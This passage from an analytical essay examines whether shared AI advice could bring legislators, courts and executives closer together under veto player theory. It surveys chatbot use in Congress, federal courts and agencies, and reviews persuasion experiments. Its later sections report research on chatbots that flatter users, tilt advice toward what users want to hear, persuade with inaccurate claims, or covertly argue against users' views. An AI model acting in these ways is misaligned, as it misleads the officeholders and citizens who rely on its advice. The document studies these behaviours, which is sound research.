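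The most recent large test is also by the theory's author. In *Constitutional Rigidity Matters*, Tsebelis (2022) compared how hard the constitutions of 94 democracies are to amend with the amendments those countries made. He found that easy amendment rules are necessary for significant amendments but don't guarantee them. His statistical model lets both the average and the spread of outcomes vary, and it fits better when he focuses on more substantial amendments. A test of the theory should allow, as this one does, for countries that could change their constitutions but didn't.

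The study supports the claim that a larger winset allows larger policy changes. It is weaker evidence about the effect of veto players being closer together, because its measure combines the rules for amendment and leaves out whether the people applying those rules agree.

Evidence from presidential systems is mixed. Pérez-Liñán and Rodríguez-Raga cite one study in which presidents' decree powers had no significant relation to free-market reforms and another in which stronger presidential powers were associated with lower tariffs. A president who can change policy by decree doesn't need shared advice to bring the other branches closer, though those branches may still be able to undo the decree.

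### How long governments last

Researchers have also tested Tsebelis's prediction that deadlocked coalitions fall sooner. In Döring's volume, Tsebelis gives the example of West Germany in 1982, where recession broke up the coalition of Social Democrats and Free Democrats. The Free Democrats then governed with the Christian Democrats, whose views were closer to theirs.

Paul Warwick tested the idea on West European governments and found that those with greater ideological distance between the partners did not last as long. Other theories had predicted that the whole parliament would matter, since a party's chances of joining a different coalition depend on the alternatives in parliament. When Warwick included the characteristics of both parliament and government, only those of the government were significant.

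This is consistent with the claim that a shared adviser could make coalitions last longer, but it doesn't show that Tsebelis's mechanism is the reason. Partners with similar views may also trust each other more and quarrel less, even in years when nothing needs to change.

### Courts and agencies

In the model, as the elected branches moved closer together, a court could adopt a narrower range of readings without being overruled. If the theory is right, courts and agencies should be bolder where the veto players are many or far apart.

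After the Single European Act of 1987 replaced unanimity with qualified majority voting, a single government could no longer protect a European Court of Justice ruling from being overturned. Tsebelis reports that Jenna Bednar, John Ferejohn and Geoffrey Garrett found that the court then became less activist.

This is one court and one reform, and there are other reasons for caution. Some of the court's boldest decisions interpreted the founding treaties, which the governments could still amend only by unanimity, so the new voting rule did not make those decisions easier to reverse. The court also kept making bold decisions. In the *Francovich* cases of 1991, four years after the Act, it held that governments could be liable for failing to implement European directives.

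Tsebelis has since applied the argument to other European voting rules. Tsebelis (2005), in *The European Convention and the Rome and Brussels IGCs*, calculated the share of all possible combinations of governments that could pass a law:

| Voting rule | Members | Combinations that can pass a law |
|---|---|---|
| Before the Treaty of Nice | 15 | 7.8% |
| Treaty of Nice (2001) | 25 | 3.6% |
| Proposal of the European Convention (2003) | 25 | 22.5% |
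| Compromise agreed in Brussels (2004) | 25 | 10.1% |

Tsebelis expected judges and officials to have more freedom under the Nice rules than under the other two rules for 25 members, but he admitted that the method ignores what governments want. If a group of like-minded governments forms one of the few winning combinations, it can pass laws all the time. Advice that made governments want more similar things could therefore reduce the court's freedom without any change to the voting rules.

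Nicos Alivizatos compared the courts of eighteen West European countries in a chapter of Döring's volume. He put countries with a constitutional court higher on his scale, because such a court can abolish a law for everyone, while an ordinary court can only decline to apply it in the case before it. He then used landmark rulings on subjects such as immigration, abortion, property and the right to strike to separate activist courts from restrained ones. According to Tsebelis's summary, the most active judges are in countries with many veto players.

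Activist courts go with several veto players more clearly in some countries than in others. Alivizatos classed the constitutional courts of Germany, Italy and France as activist, and Germany and Italy usually have several veto players. But among countries without a constitutional court, he also classed the judges of Britain and Sweden as activist, and Tsebelis's chapter in the same book names those two as places where judges should matter less. Britain and Sweden still score below Germany and Italy, partly because the scale gives higher scores to countries with a constitutional court. Constitutions that spread power among several veto players may also create strong courts, in which case neither the veto players nor the courts would explain the other.

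The scale also mixes readings of ordinary statutes with constitutional rulings, which a new law can't reverse. The two are hard to separate in practice. Alivizatos cites figures showing that by 1985 the German Constitutional Court had upheld 1,080 federal and state laws by interpreting them in a way that fitted the constitution. By 1987 it had struck down 391. A parliament that disliked one of the court's interpretations could not be sure a new law would survive.

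Susanne Lohmann's study of Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, is better suited to this question because it follows one institution while the distance between the veto players changes. Lohmann found that between 1957 and 1992 the bank was more independent when opposing parties controlled the two chambers of parliament. The bank's legal guarantees and the public's fear of inflation were present whether or not control was divided, so they can't easily explain the difference. However, the study covers only one agency, and an unusually respected one.

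In general, an agency's autonomy depends on more than whether it can be overruled. Terry Moe and Michael Caldwell argue that American agencies have less autonomy than British ones because American laws prescribe their procedures in great detail. Thomas Hammond and Jack Knott argue that an agency with several political masters has more autonomy because it can rely on their disagreements. Tsebelis reconciles these views by arguing that several veto players will write detailed rules to protect their bargain from later interference, if they can agree on those rules. A single veto player doesn't need such rules because it can tell the agency what to do at any time.

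By that reasoning, branches that converged on a shared adviser's view might write shorter laws and give officials fewer formal rules. But the officials would have less real freedom, because a united government could quickly correct any decision it disliked.

Tsebelis treats disagreement among veto players as necessary but not sufficient for judicial and bureaucratic independence. Some judges never use the freedom they have, so he expects countries with many veto players to show both more independent decisions on average and more variation. Convergence would then mostly affect bold courts, because cautious courts that already followed the legislature's wishes would lose only freedom they weren't using.

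A bold court might respond by basing more of its rulings on the constitution, because a united legislature can't overturn those by ordinary law. Tsebelis warns that doing this constantly may lead politicians to reconsider the court's role. Politicians can also amend the constitution. Alivizatos notes that France and Germany both did so in the early 1990s to pass immigration laws that their constitutional courts had blocked or were expected to block. Such amendments need large majorities, which are easier to assemble when the parties already agree.

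## How far do officeholders in different branches use the same AI systems?

AI advice can bring officeholders' positions closer only if they use the same system or systems that give similar advice. In the United States, which has the best data, people in Congress, the courts and the executive branch all use chatbots from a few companies, chiefly OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Far fewer say they use them to help decide what they think.

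### Congress

Both chambers of Congress allow staff to use ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft Copilot for official work. The House also allows Anthropic's Claude. Aubrey Wilson of the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that trains congressional staff, said in June that the Senate had not approved Claude (interviewed in Tews 2026, *Can Congress Use AI?*).

In March 2026, a Senate memo cleared ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot for use with official data. Since 2023 the Senate had allowed ChatGPT and the forerunners of the other two only for research and evaluation or with non-sensitive data, according to FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data*. The memo gives every Senate employee free access to Copilot and one free licence for either ChatGPT or Gemini, according to the full text in 404 Media's *Here's the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot for Use*. The House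 bought 6,000 Copilot licences in 2025, and staff were using roughly half of them by the summer of 2026, according to The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*.

The systems staff use can differ considerably from these lists. That summer an aide to Representative Anna Paulina Luna pasted Claude's answer, time stamp included, into the public summary of an amendment to a defence bill. Luna told the Post that she prefers Grok, which the House has not cleared. Another Republican aide keeps a database of reporters in a personal Claude account. Some members have banned AI from their offices altogether. Most of the staff the Post interviewed did not know the rules, and nobody could name a case in which either chamber had enforced them.

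Wilson reported in *Keeping Pace*, her foundation's newsletter, that neither chamber of Congress had formally approved AI agents by April 2026. An agent is software that carries out a whole task without a person directing each step. Wilson knew of no parliament that had approved them. For now, then, a congressional aide has to ask a question and read the answer, so there is at least one person between the system and the officeholder.

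### The courts

Judges appear to use AI less than congressional staff do, and the tool they use most is built for legal research. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey emailed in December 2025 to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active federal judges. Of the 112 who replied, 61.6% had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but 22.4% did so weekly or daily. The most widely used was the AI research tool in Westlaw, a legal database owned by Thomson Reuters, which 38.4% had used.

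The next table sets the judges' use of general chatbots beside the chambers' approved lists.

| Chatbot | House | Senate | Judges who had used it at work | Judges who used it weekly or daily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | approved | approved | 28.6% | 4.5% |
| Copilot | approved | approved | 15.2% | 2.7% |
| Gemini | approved | approved | 15.2% | 2.7% |
| Claude | approved | not approved | 0.9% | 0% |

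Judges also use the chatbots that Congress has approved, but few consult any one of them often. Their clerks may use them more. Judges reported that someone else in their chambers used AI for legal research in 39.8% of chambers, while 30.0% of judges used it for that purpose themselves. Several said they did not know what their staff did. Judges who never open a chatbot can still see AI output. One reads Gemini's answer when it appears in a Google search, and another uses no AI but has a spouse who uses it and shares the findings.

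The survey by Jaitley and colleagues has little data on the judges who matter most in veto player theory. It left out the Supreme Court justices because there are so few of them, though they have the last word on whether an American law survives. Only six courts of appeals judges replied, and most answers came from trial and bankruptcy judges, who rarely decide the fate of a federal law. The judges who replied may also differ from those who did not, either because they find AI interesting or because they have nothing to hide.

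### The executive branch and the states

US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in 2025, up from 1,757 the year before, in an official inventory covering 56 agencies, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Half of these uses, 1,818, were in operation or on trial, and many had nothing to do with advice. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) lists pattern recognition and predictive modelling among the common kinds. Agencies classed 445 uses as high-impact, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* (2026), but that label concerns decisions about individual citizens, such as those made by the Department of Veterans Affairs, which reported 215 high-impact uses.

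The inventory also leaves out most of the uses that matter here. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House Office of Management and Budget, calls it impracticable to list every use of ordinary commercial products. Agencies certify such uses together on a form, and the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt from both the inventory and the form. If an official asked an off-the-shelf chatbot whether a rule should be stricter, that use would probably not be among the inventory's 3,611 entries.

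*Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), from the congressional watchdog GAO, is slightly more relevant because it counts uses of generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images. It found that such uses at 11 agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024, when they made up about a quarter of all the AI uses those agencies reported.

The executive branch and Congress share some suppliers. Several developers offer agencies a year of access for a dollar or less through OneGov, a government purchasing programme, according to FedScoop. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google announced such deals in August 2025. Defense Department staff used a version of Gemini to build more than 103,000 agents in about five weeks in the spring of 2026. But the executive branch can drop a supplier quickly. In March 2026 the State Department stopped using Claude on President Trump's orders, TechRadar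 reported. Congressional offices choose their own systems from an approved list, so no single order would move all of them to another system.

The President holds the veto in this branch, but these figures describe the people who write the briefings and do not measure what the President consults.

There is less data on state governments. In a survey by the National Conference of State Legislatures, 44% of legislative staff used AI in 2025, up from 20% in 2024, according to the newsletter State of the Art, which names ChatGPT and Copilot. Smart Cities Dive reported that 82% of state chief information officers told their national association that employees used generative AI in their daily work, up from 53%. The executive figure is much higher partly because it is the share of states where some employees use AI, while the legislative figure is the share of staff who use it.

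Legislators without staff may rely on AI most. Amber Hulse, a Republican state senator in South Dakota, where lawmakers have no full-time staff, told the Post that she uses it for policy research, speeches and writing legislation. With nobody else to check the answers, such a legislator might give AI advice more weight than a member of Congress would, though no survey has measured this.

### What counts as the same system

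Two officeholders who both "use ChatGPT" may share less than that suggests, and two who use different products may share more.

| What they share | Example | Would they get the same advice? |
|---|---|---|
| The product and its settings | Two Senate offices using Copilot | Usually |
| The model, with different instructions or filters | Copilot in the House, and a version without its political filter | On most policy questions |
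| The model, inside different products | ChatGPT, and a search tool that runs on an OpenAI model | Less often, because each product draws on its own sources |
| Only the company | An old and a new model from one developer | Not necessarily |

Copilot has run largely on OpenAI's models, so an aide who chooses it over ChatGPT may still get answers from a closely related model. CoCounsel, a legal assistant that 20.6% of the judges had used, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 when it came out in 2023, and its owner has since added models from other companies. However, a legal research tool looks up cases and statutes before it tells its user what the law is, so a common model would matter less there than in an open question about what the law should be.

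Filters probably restrict policy advice less than they restrict partisan writing. The House's Copilot refuses to criticise parties, politicians or political groups, so a staffer can't use it to write an attack on the other side. It would presumably still answer a question about how strictly to regulate an industry. If the filter did block such questions, the weight would fall to zero, as it does with any refusal, unless the staffer switched to another chatbot.

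The branches can converge if their AI systems give similar advice, even if different companies make them. Suppose that, on the earlier scale, ChatGPT recommends 50 to the Senate, Claude recommends 52 to the House, and Gemini recommends 48 to the President. With a weight of 0.5, the Senate moves to 40, the House to 56 and the President to 59. If the status quo is 20, the winset runs from 20 to 60, as it did when all three used one adviser. The chatbots Vasilyev tested seldom disagreed about whether a presidential action was good or bad, so a government could have three suppliers and still, in effect, one adviser. But his test did not ask for policies on a scale, and agreeing on a direction is easier than agreeing on a number.

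An update, by contrast, reaches only the people who use the updated system. In the earlier example, with a weight of 0.8 and the law at 50, an update to a common adviser allowed any policy from 50 to 66 to pass. Suppose instead that the branches use three separate systems, all recommending 50, and an update changes only the Senate's recommendation, to 65. The Senate's position rises to 58, but the House is still at 52 and accepts nothing above 54, so the winset is 4 points long instead of 16. If only the President's system changes, the Senate stays at 46 and the House at 52, so nothing can pass.

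Separate suppliers protect existing laws much better against a sudden update than against gradual convergence. It is hard to tell how much they protect laws in the United States because, according to Wilson, neither chamber of Congress publishes its list of approved tools, and a user cannot easily find out which model a product is running.

### Drafting, research and advice

Much of the AI use that officials describe would not change which policy they want, such as when a staffer asks for a list of television stations or a shorter press release. This use adds nothing to the weight in the model.

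Research is less clear-cut. Representative Mike Flood told the Post that, while working on a housing bill that passed in 2026, he asked a chatbot where private equity firms were buying up single-family homes. That is a factual question, but the answer can change which policy looks best. Senator Tommy Tuberville goes further. He talks to ChatGPT about Medicare and Medicaid on long drives across Alabama, and he compares it to talking to an expert. Staff can also influence what members hear before they decide. One Republican aide said his subcommittee had used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and questions to ask them.

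The best figure on AI advice in Washington comes from a survey by the consultancy Penta Group of 2,060 policymakers and senior staff in Congress, the administration and federal agencies. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reported that 27% said AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025, which puts AI level with experts and web searches. Six in ten used AI at least once a day, most often for background research (42%) and for writing and editing (40%).

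"Informs their perspective" could mean anything from supplying one statistic to making a recommendation that someone followed, and the published results do not break the 27% down by branch or by chatbot. They show that AI has become a common source of views among federal policymakers, but not that those policymakers use the same AI systems.

The survey shows a party gap. Among Republicans, 30% found AI helpful in shaping their perspectives and 5% avoided it in their daily work, compared with 23% and 13% of Democrats. At the time, Republicans held the presidency and both chambers but needed Democratic votes to end a filibuster, so Democratic senators, whose party uses AI less, limited what most Republican bills could do. However, the gap is small, and the survey included many people who have no vote in either chamber.

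Judges report much less use of AI in their decisions. Five of the 110 who answered the question said they use AI to inform decisions, and two said they use it to make them. Both figures may be too low, since few judges would be eager to admit such use, even in a confidential survey. A judge who uses AI only for legal research, as 30% did, may also be influenced by which cases it finds.

Officials' chatbot prompts are rarely public, but in 2025 New Scientist used freedom of information law to obtain the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. Alongside a question unrelated to policy, about which podcasts he should appear on, he had asked why small British businesses were slow to adopt AI, which bears directly on a minister's policies.

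Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper Dagens industri in August 2025 that he often used ChatGPT and its French rival Le Chat for a second opinion, asking what others had done and whether the government should do the complete opposite. An officeholder who asks for the opposite view may not be pulled toward the system's own position. Kristersson is also one player in a coalition, so his use of these systems would affect the winset only if it moved him relative to the other parties whose agreement he needs.

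## Does shared AI advice draw officeholders together or push them apart?

The best evidence about officeholders themselves comes from the public record of Congress. In *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, Nicholas Decker (2026) ran the Congressional Record and the full text of every bill from the last two Congresses through Pangram, a program that estimates whether a person or an AI wrote a text. Pangram classed 25% of the documents in the Record's latest three months as AI-generated. The share was about 26% for Extensions of Remarks, where members place tributes and editorials they don't deliver aloud, and 3% for floor speeches.

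Decker then had Claude rate how liberal or conservative each text was on five dimensions: economic policy, social policy, spending, the scope of the federal government, and partisanship. The ratings correlated well with standard scores based on members' votes. In both parties, AI-written text was more socially progressive than human-written text, even after he controlled for each member's ideology. The difference was about 30% of the gap between the parties. Bills showed a smaller lean in the same direction, but the lean came from resolutions, most of which express an opinion without making law. Among substantive bills, AI-written and human-written texts did not differ.

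Even if the lean is real, it may not bring the parties closer together. Put the average Democratic text at 0 on a social scale and the average Republican text at 100. If AI moved both 30 points toward the progressive end, they would be at −30 and 70, still 100 points apart. An adviser at −50 with a weight of 0.3 would also move texts by 30 points on average, but it would move Democratic texts 15 points and Republican texts 45, cutting the gap to 70. Decker's 30% figure is consistent with both patterns.

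The lean may also come from how he measured it. Claude scored texts that Claude or a similar chatbot may have written, so if it scores typical chatbot phrasing as progressive, a lean would appear without any change in what members want. Decker suspects that he is picking up the writing style of AI companies' products. He also suspects that members choose which texts to hand over to AI. An office might use AI for a resolution honouring a local charity and write its own speech on taxes, and the resolution would sound more progressive whoever wrote it. Pangram can also make mistakes. Decker calls it exceptionally accurate, but one of his readers doubted that any detector could avoid false positives altogether, and they are likely in ceremonial prose because it is formulaic.

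Decker first reported that staff who change offices bring their AI use with them, but the evidence for this disappeared when he corrected an error in how he had removed the general upward trend in AI use. The post's opening summary still makes the claim. The correction doesn't affect the finding about ideology, but it removes a possible way to separate the effect of the tool from the choice to use it. If staff had carried AI into offices that would not otherwise have used it, changes in those offices' texts would have been easier to attribute to AI.

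Decker concludes that AI has not influenced legislation, but a scan of texts can't establish that. Lawyers who work for each chamber draft the legal language of most bills, so a bill could get its main idea from a chatbot without containing any AI-written sentences. A reader from the POPVOX Foundation pointed out that AI could also affect oversight and the quality of legislation, which Decker didn't measure. Still, the result for substantive bills is evidence against a large effect so far.

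A member who uses AI only for speeches might still be influenced by it. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), a study of chatbots before Sweden's 2026 election, cites experiments in which a writing assistant's opinionated suggestions shifted users' attitudes, sometimes without their noticing. If this happens to members or their speechwriters, the lean in the Record could come before a change in positions.

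### How far AI moves the public

Experiments on members of the public measure changes in opinion directly. The largest comparison of AI with human persuaders is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). British adults rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat with an AI or a person arguing for a set position, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about something non-political.

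AI moved people about 14 points further than the control chat did. Elite competitive debaters, who had researched the issues and could win cash prizes, moved them 8.3 points, and professional canvassers 6.9. The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplied, about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length and speed, it did no better than debaters they had coached.

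Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. In the model, the adviser's point can therefore be far from where the facts would lead, and officeholders may still move toward it.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who replied. A person who starts at 50 and moves 12.9 points toward full agreement has covered about a quarter of the distance, which corresponds to a weight of 0.26 in the model. Moving 1.9 points corresponds to 0.04. With the status quo at 20 and the adviser at 50, the winset would grow from 20 points to about 30 at the higher weight, but only to about 22 at the lower one. The conversion is rough, because agreement with a statement is not a position on a policy scale, but it shows that the size of the winset depends heavily on whether officeholders keep consulting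 the system.

The setting matters even more than the passage of time. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three experiences:

- a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up over eight weeks
- an ordinary chatbot
- an ordinary chatbot, followed by one conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them

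Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't make its users sit through an argument. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, similarly argues that real politics shows no sign of the persuasive power that models show in studies.

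This reassurance may apply less to legislators than to voters. The covert chatbot could argue only when users raised the subject, and few people discuss economic policy with a chatbot every day, though a legislative aide might. Officials who ask a chatbot to make the case for a policy also start the kind of conversation that persuaded people.

Some models also persuade better than others. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that they outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. Branches that use different systems could therefore give different weight to the same policy recommendation.

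### Influence without talking about policy

A chatbot can change which policies people support without mentioning any of them. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two versions of GPT-4o, one that reasoned from moral rules, such as a ban on causing harm, and one that reasoned from consequences. In their first experiment, 124 people discussed 20 moral dilemmas with one of the two versions. Their judgments moved toward that version's principles, and most of the shift remained two weeks later.

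In the second experiment, 274 Americans either discussed the dilemmas with one of the chatbots or answered them alone. They then imagined that their local government was considering 11 new policies and rated each one. The rule-based chatbot strengthened people's attachment to moral rules, which lowered their agreement with ten of the policies and their willingness to vote for all 11. The list included abortion rights, gun restrictions, mandatory vaccination and the death penalty, so the effect did not favour left or right. Lyu and colleagues attribute the result to people feeling more responsible for harm they cause by acting than for harm they allow. The consequence-based chatbot had no consistent effect on policy ratings, perhaps because people who care about consequences can still disagree about what those will be.

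In the model, the rule-based chatbot resembles a cautious adviser whose position is always the status quo. Such an adviser made change harder while bringing the branches closer together. But the experiment was small and asked only about new policies. Repealing a law is also an action that can cause harm, and nobody tested whether the chatbot made people reluctant to repeal laws too.

### Why officeholders may respond differently

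Researchers have hardly studied how politicians respond to AI advice. Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, observe that most work treats chatbots as objects of study or threats to democracy and seldom asks whether a legislator can rely on them. Their own study tests the advice without involving legislators. They gave six models 15 Romanian law proposals and asked each model for the most likely official justification.

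Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 4.64 out of 5 for how closely its justifications for bills matched the real ones, and two versions of GPT-5 each scored 4.63. The models did well on routine bills, such as those that carry out EU directives, but invented plausible reasons for politically unusual ones. Legislators who consult different companies' systems might therefore receive similar reasons for a bill, though the test did not measure whether the models would recommend the bill.

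The nearest experiment on people making real decisions involved scientific reviewers. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, ran a randomised trial at ICML, a large machine learning conference. Some reviewers had to work without chatbots, while others could use them to understand papers and polish their own text but not to judge the work. Of those with permission, 91.5% reported using a chatbot, against 22.5% of those without. Yet acceptance rates and average scores hardly differed between the two policies, at 27.0% and 26.5% of papers accepted and average scores of 3.31 and 3.32.

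This suggests that people can use AI heavily in their work without reaching different decisions, at least when they don't ask it for a verdict. However, 36.5% of those allowed limited help admitted to a prohibited use. Average scores are also a poor guide to convergence, because reviewers could move closer together without changing the average.

Officeholders are likely to resist persuasion more than the average participant in these studies. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) tested chatbots that argued for higher or lower defence spending. People with strong views, particularly at the ideological extremes, were more likely to resist or to move the other way. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's advantage over human persuaders was smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points compared with 7.0). Politicians tend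 to know more than the public and hold stronger views, and they have made public promises that are hard to break. A senator whose private opinion shifts may still vote as before, and then the ideal point that matters for the winset has not moved.

Advice also often reaches officeholders second-hand, through a memo that an aide wrote with AI. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a 2025 study of British adults, found that a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message the model had written. An officeholder who reads a memo doesn't have that conversation, though the aide who wrote it may have.

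Other habits could make officials easier to persuade. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as the best time of day to exercise, with what they believed was either a chatbot or another person. An AI wrote the replies in both cases. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less, because they assumed its position was fixed, and changed their minds more. Politicians are used to arguing, but usually with people who have votes, so they might not bother to argue with a chatbot.

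### Advice that tells people what they want to hear

These experiments mostly use a chatbot that argues for one position. A chatbot that adjusts its advice to each user might instead push officeholders apart. Egorov and Sonin (2026) formally model this risk in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*. Their AI has better information than the user about some relevant fact, and its objective rewards both accuracy and the user's perceived welfare. It therefore tilts its advice toward what the user would like to believe.

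In the running example, the relevant fact might be how many accidents strict rules prevent. The President favours strict rules and would presumably like to hear a high number, while the Senate would like to hear a low one. An AI of this kind would give the President a higher estimate than it would give the Senate.

The effect depends on whether users notice the AI's tilt. A President who knows about the tilt can subtract it, but still learns less than from an honest adviser, because the AI's answers also respond less to the real number of accidents. Users who underestimate the tilt mistake it for information, so their political preferences distort their factual beliefs, and people with different preferences move further apart.

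Egorov and Sonin also find that better-informed people receive more informative and less slanted advice. This might protect officeholders with expert staff and leave legislators without staff more exposed.

The best experimental evidence suggests that ordinary chatbots flatter users without pushing them apart. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, including investments, gifts to strangers and support for public policies. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided either without a chatbot, after talking to an ordinary one, or after talking to one that the researchers had told to be more flattering.

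The ordinary chatbot flattered people, giving 63% more arguments for their initial leaning than against it. Yet it brought the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. It significantly narrowed the gap in ten of the 30 tasks and significantly widened it in only one, about as many as chance would produce. The more flattering version narrowed the gap less, but did not widen it compared with no chatbot. Most of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected polarisation. Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot gave enough useful information to outweigh its flattery.

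This is the strongest evidence that shared advice would draw people together, and the weekly AI users in the study converged more than the others. But most of the tasks had nothing to do with politics, and the participants had no reputation or party to defend. Conlon and Schwardmann also cite work by Rathje and colleagues, who found that standard chatbots had no effect on attitudes toward four highly polarised political issues. The weight might therefore be close to zero on the subjects that divide the branches most.

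Officeholders could also seek out systems that agree with them. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) had 1,000 people spend a few minutes discussing a controversial topic with an AI assistant instructed to take one side. People who shared the assistant's opinion found it more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive. If politicians choose assistants on this basis, each party could settle on a different one. This preference does not seem to extend to constant praise, however, since Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated the more flattering chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable.

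### One system, opposite recommendations

A chatbot can give different people different advice without flattering them. Miyazaki and Hall (2026), in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, tested five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI during Japan's February 2026 election. They wrote 36,300 profiles of imaginary voters, varying their gender, region and policy views, and asked each model which party the voter should support.

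Stating a policy view changed the chance of a particular recommendation by 50 to 98 percentage points, while demographic details changed it by 0.5 to 7. Models became far more likely to recommend the governing Liberal Democratic Party when a voter supported amending the constitution, and the Japanese Communist Party when a voter opposed it. Voting advice is meant to match voters to parties, so this alone isn't a fault. But all five models favoured the Communists even though other left-wing parties held the same positions on the relevant issues.

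Miyazaki and Hall trace this pattern to the models' sources. The Communist Party's website and newspaper are open to AI search tools, and the models often mistook the newspaper for independent journalism. Major Japanese news organisations block those tools because of copyright concerns, according to *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor*, a summary from APARC, a Stanford research centre. Using models from different companies would not have solved the problem, since they all drew on the same lopsided supply of open sources.

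The pattern suggests that a shared system could unite officeholders within each camp while driving the camps apart. In the earlier Senate, 100 members are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and a bill needs 60 votes. If the system recommends 20 to everyone below 50 and 80 to everyone above, and every senator gives the advice a weight of 0.5, the two pivotal senators move from 40 and 60 to 30 and 70.

The range of laws that nobody can change therefore doubles from 20 points to 40, while the highest policy that could replace a law at 20 falls from 60 to 40. Yet each half of the chamber now spans 25 points instead of 50, so a researcher who looked only within the parties would see convergence and might expect more laws to pass.

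The study measured what the models recommended to invented voters, not how real people responded. A senator is also unlikely to ask a chatbot which party to join, but the same thing could happen with policy questions if staff mention the senator's views when they ask.

### How tailoring changes the winset

In the earlier model, k measures how far personalisation shifts the advice from the adviser's point toward the officeholder's own position. A k below 1 only weakens the pull toward the adviser's point. At k = 1, all officeholders hear their own opinions and nobody moves. Officeholders move apart only if k is above 1, because the advice is then more extreme than the recipient's own position.

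The next table shows the results in the running example for an adviser's point of 50, a weight of 0.5 and a status quo of 20.

| Tailoring (k) | President hears | Senate hears | President moves to | Senate moves to | Winset from 20 | Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 60 | 40 | 20 to 60 | 40 to 60 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 40 | 65 | 35 | 20 to 50 | 35 to 65 |
| 1 | 70 | 30 | 70 | 30 | 20 to 40 | 30 to 70 |
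| 1.5 | 80 | 20 | 75 | 25 | 20 to 30 | 25 to 75 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 80 | 20 | nothing | 20 to 80 |

When k is above 1 and the adviser's point is in the old core, the winset can't grow, whatever the status quo. The officeholders' old positions all lie inside the new core, so by the absorption rule the new positions absorb them. Any change that the advised officeholders all accept would therefore also have passed before the advice.

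As with unequal weights, the officeholder who limits the change matters most. If the adviser told the Senate alone what it already thinks, the gain from the advice at this status quo would disappear, whereas doing the same for the President alone would make no difference.

Conlon and Schwardmann's results suggest that k is between 0 and 1 for ordinary chatbots, since the gap between people narrowed. The more flattering version had a higher k, but apparently no higher than 1. The slight partisan lean in ChatGPT's personalised answers during the 2026 US election is also consistent with a low k.

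An AI system can also help people deliberate without recommending anything, in which case it has no adviser's point. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) had people spend seven minutes with a chatbot before discussing a disputed policy in groups of three. The chatbot asked them what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Their discussions then scored 0.31 standard deviations higher for quality than those of groups that had watched an unrelated video, and the gain was largest where members disagreed. Participants also reported more empathy toward people on the other side.

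Such a chatbot might raise a player's willingness to compromise, which Ganghof calls its sacrifice ratio, without changing its ideal point. If the Senate's ratio rose from 0.6 to 0.8, for example, the range it accepts would widen from 12 points to 16. This is only a possibility, because Li and colleagues did not test whether people accepted policies they had previously rejected.

### When shared facts widen the gap

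Even an honest adviser that tells everyone the same thing can push officeholders apart. An officeholder's ideal point depends on both goals and beliefs, and AI is good at changing beliefs. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conspiracy theories, an AI that supplied facts and counterarguments without trying to persuade reduced belief in the theories by 11.6 points, compared with 3.8 points for an AI told to persuade without evidence.

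Suppose that if both knew the true accident rate, the Senate would want a strictness of 30 and the President would want 70. The Senate overestimates the rate and wants 40, while the President underestimates it and wants 60. Their mistakes shrink the gap between them from 40 points to 20, which partly hides how much their goals differ.

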